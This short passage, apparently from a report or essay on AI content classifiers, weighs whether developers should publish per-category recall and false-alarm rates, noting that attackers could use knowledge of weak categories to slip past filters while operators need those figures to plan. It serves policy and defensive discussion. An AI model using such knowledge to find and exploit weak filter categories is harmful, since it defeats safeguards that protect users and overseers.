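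The security benefit of withholding per-category results depends on the model and the harm. Anyone can download an open-weight classifier and measure its recall by category, so withholding those figures delays an attacker only a little. The case for withholding is stronger for a closed system and a category such as biological weapons. It is weak for false alarm rates, since an attacker gains little from knowing that a filter blocks too many harmless questions about self-harm.

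Operators need the names of the weak categories. A company that runs a music service can't plan around a recall of 52% unless it knows that the figure is for copyright. Developers who don't publish the full table of results by category can still give it to operators under a confidentiality agreement.
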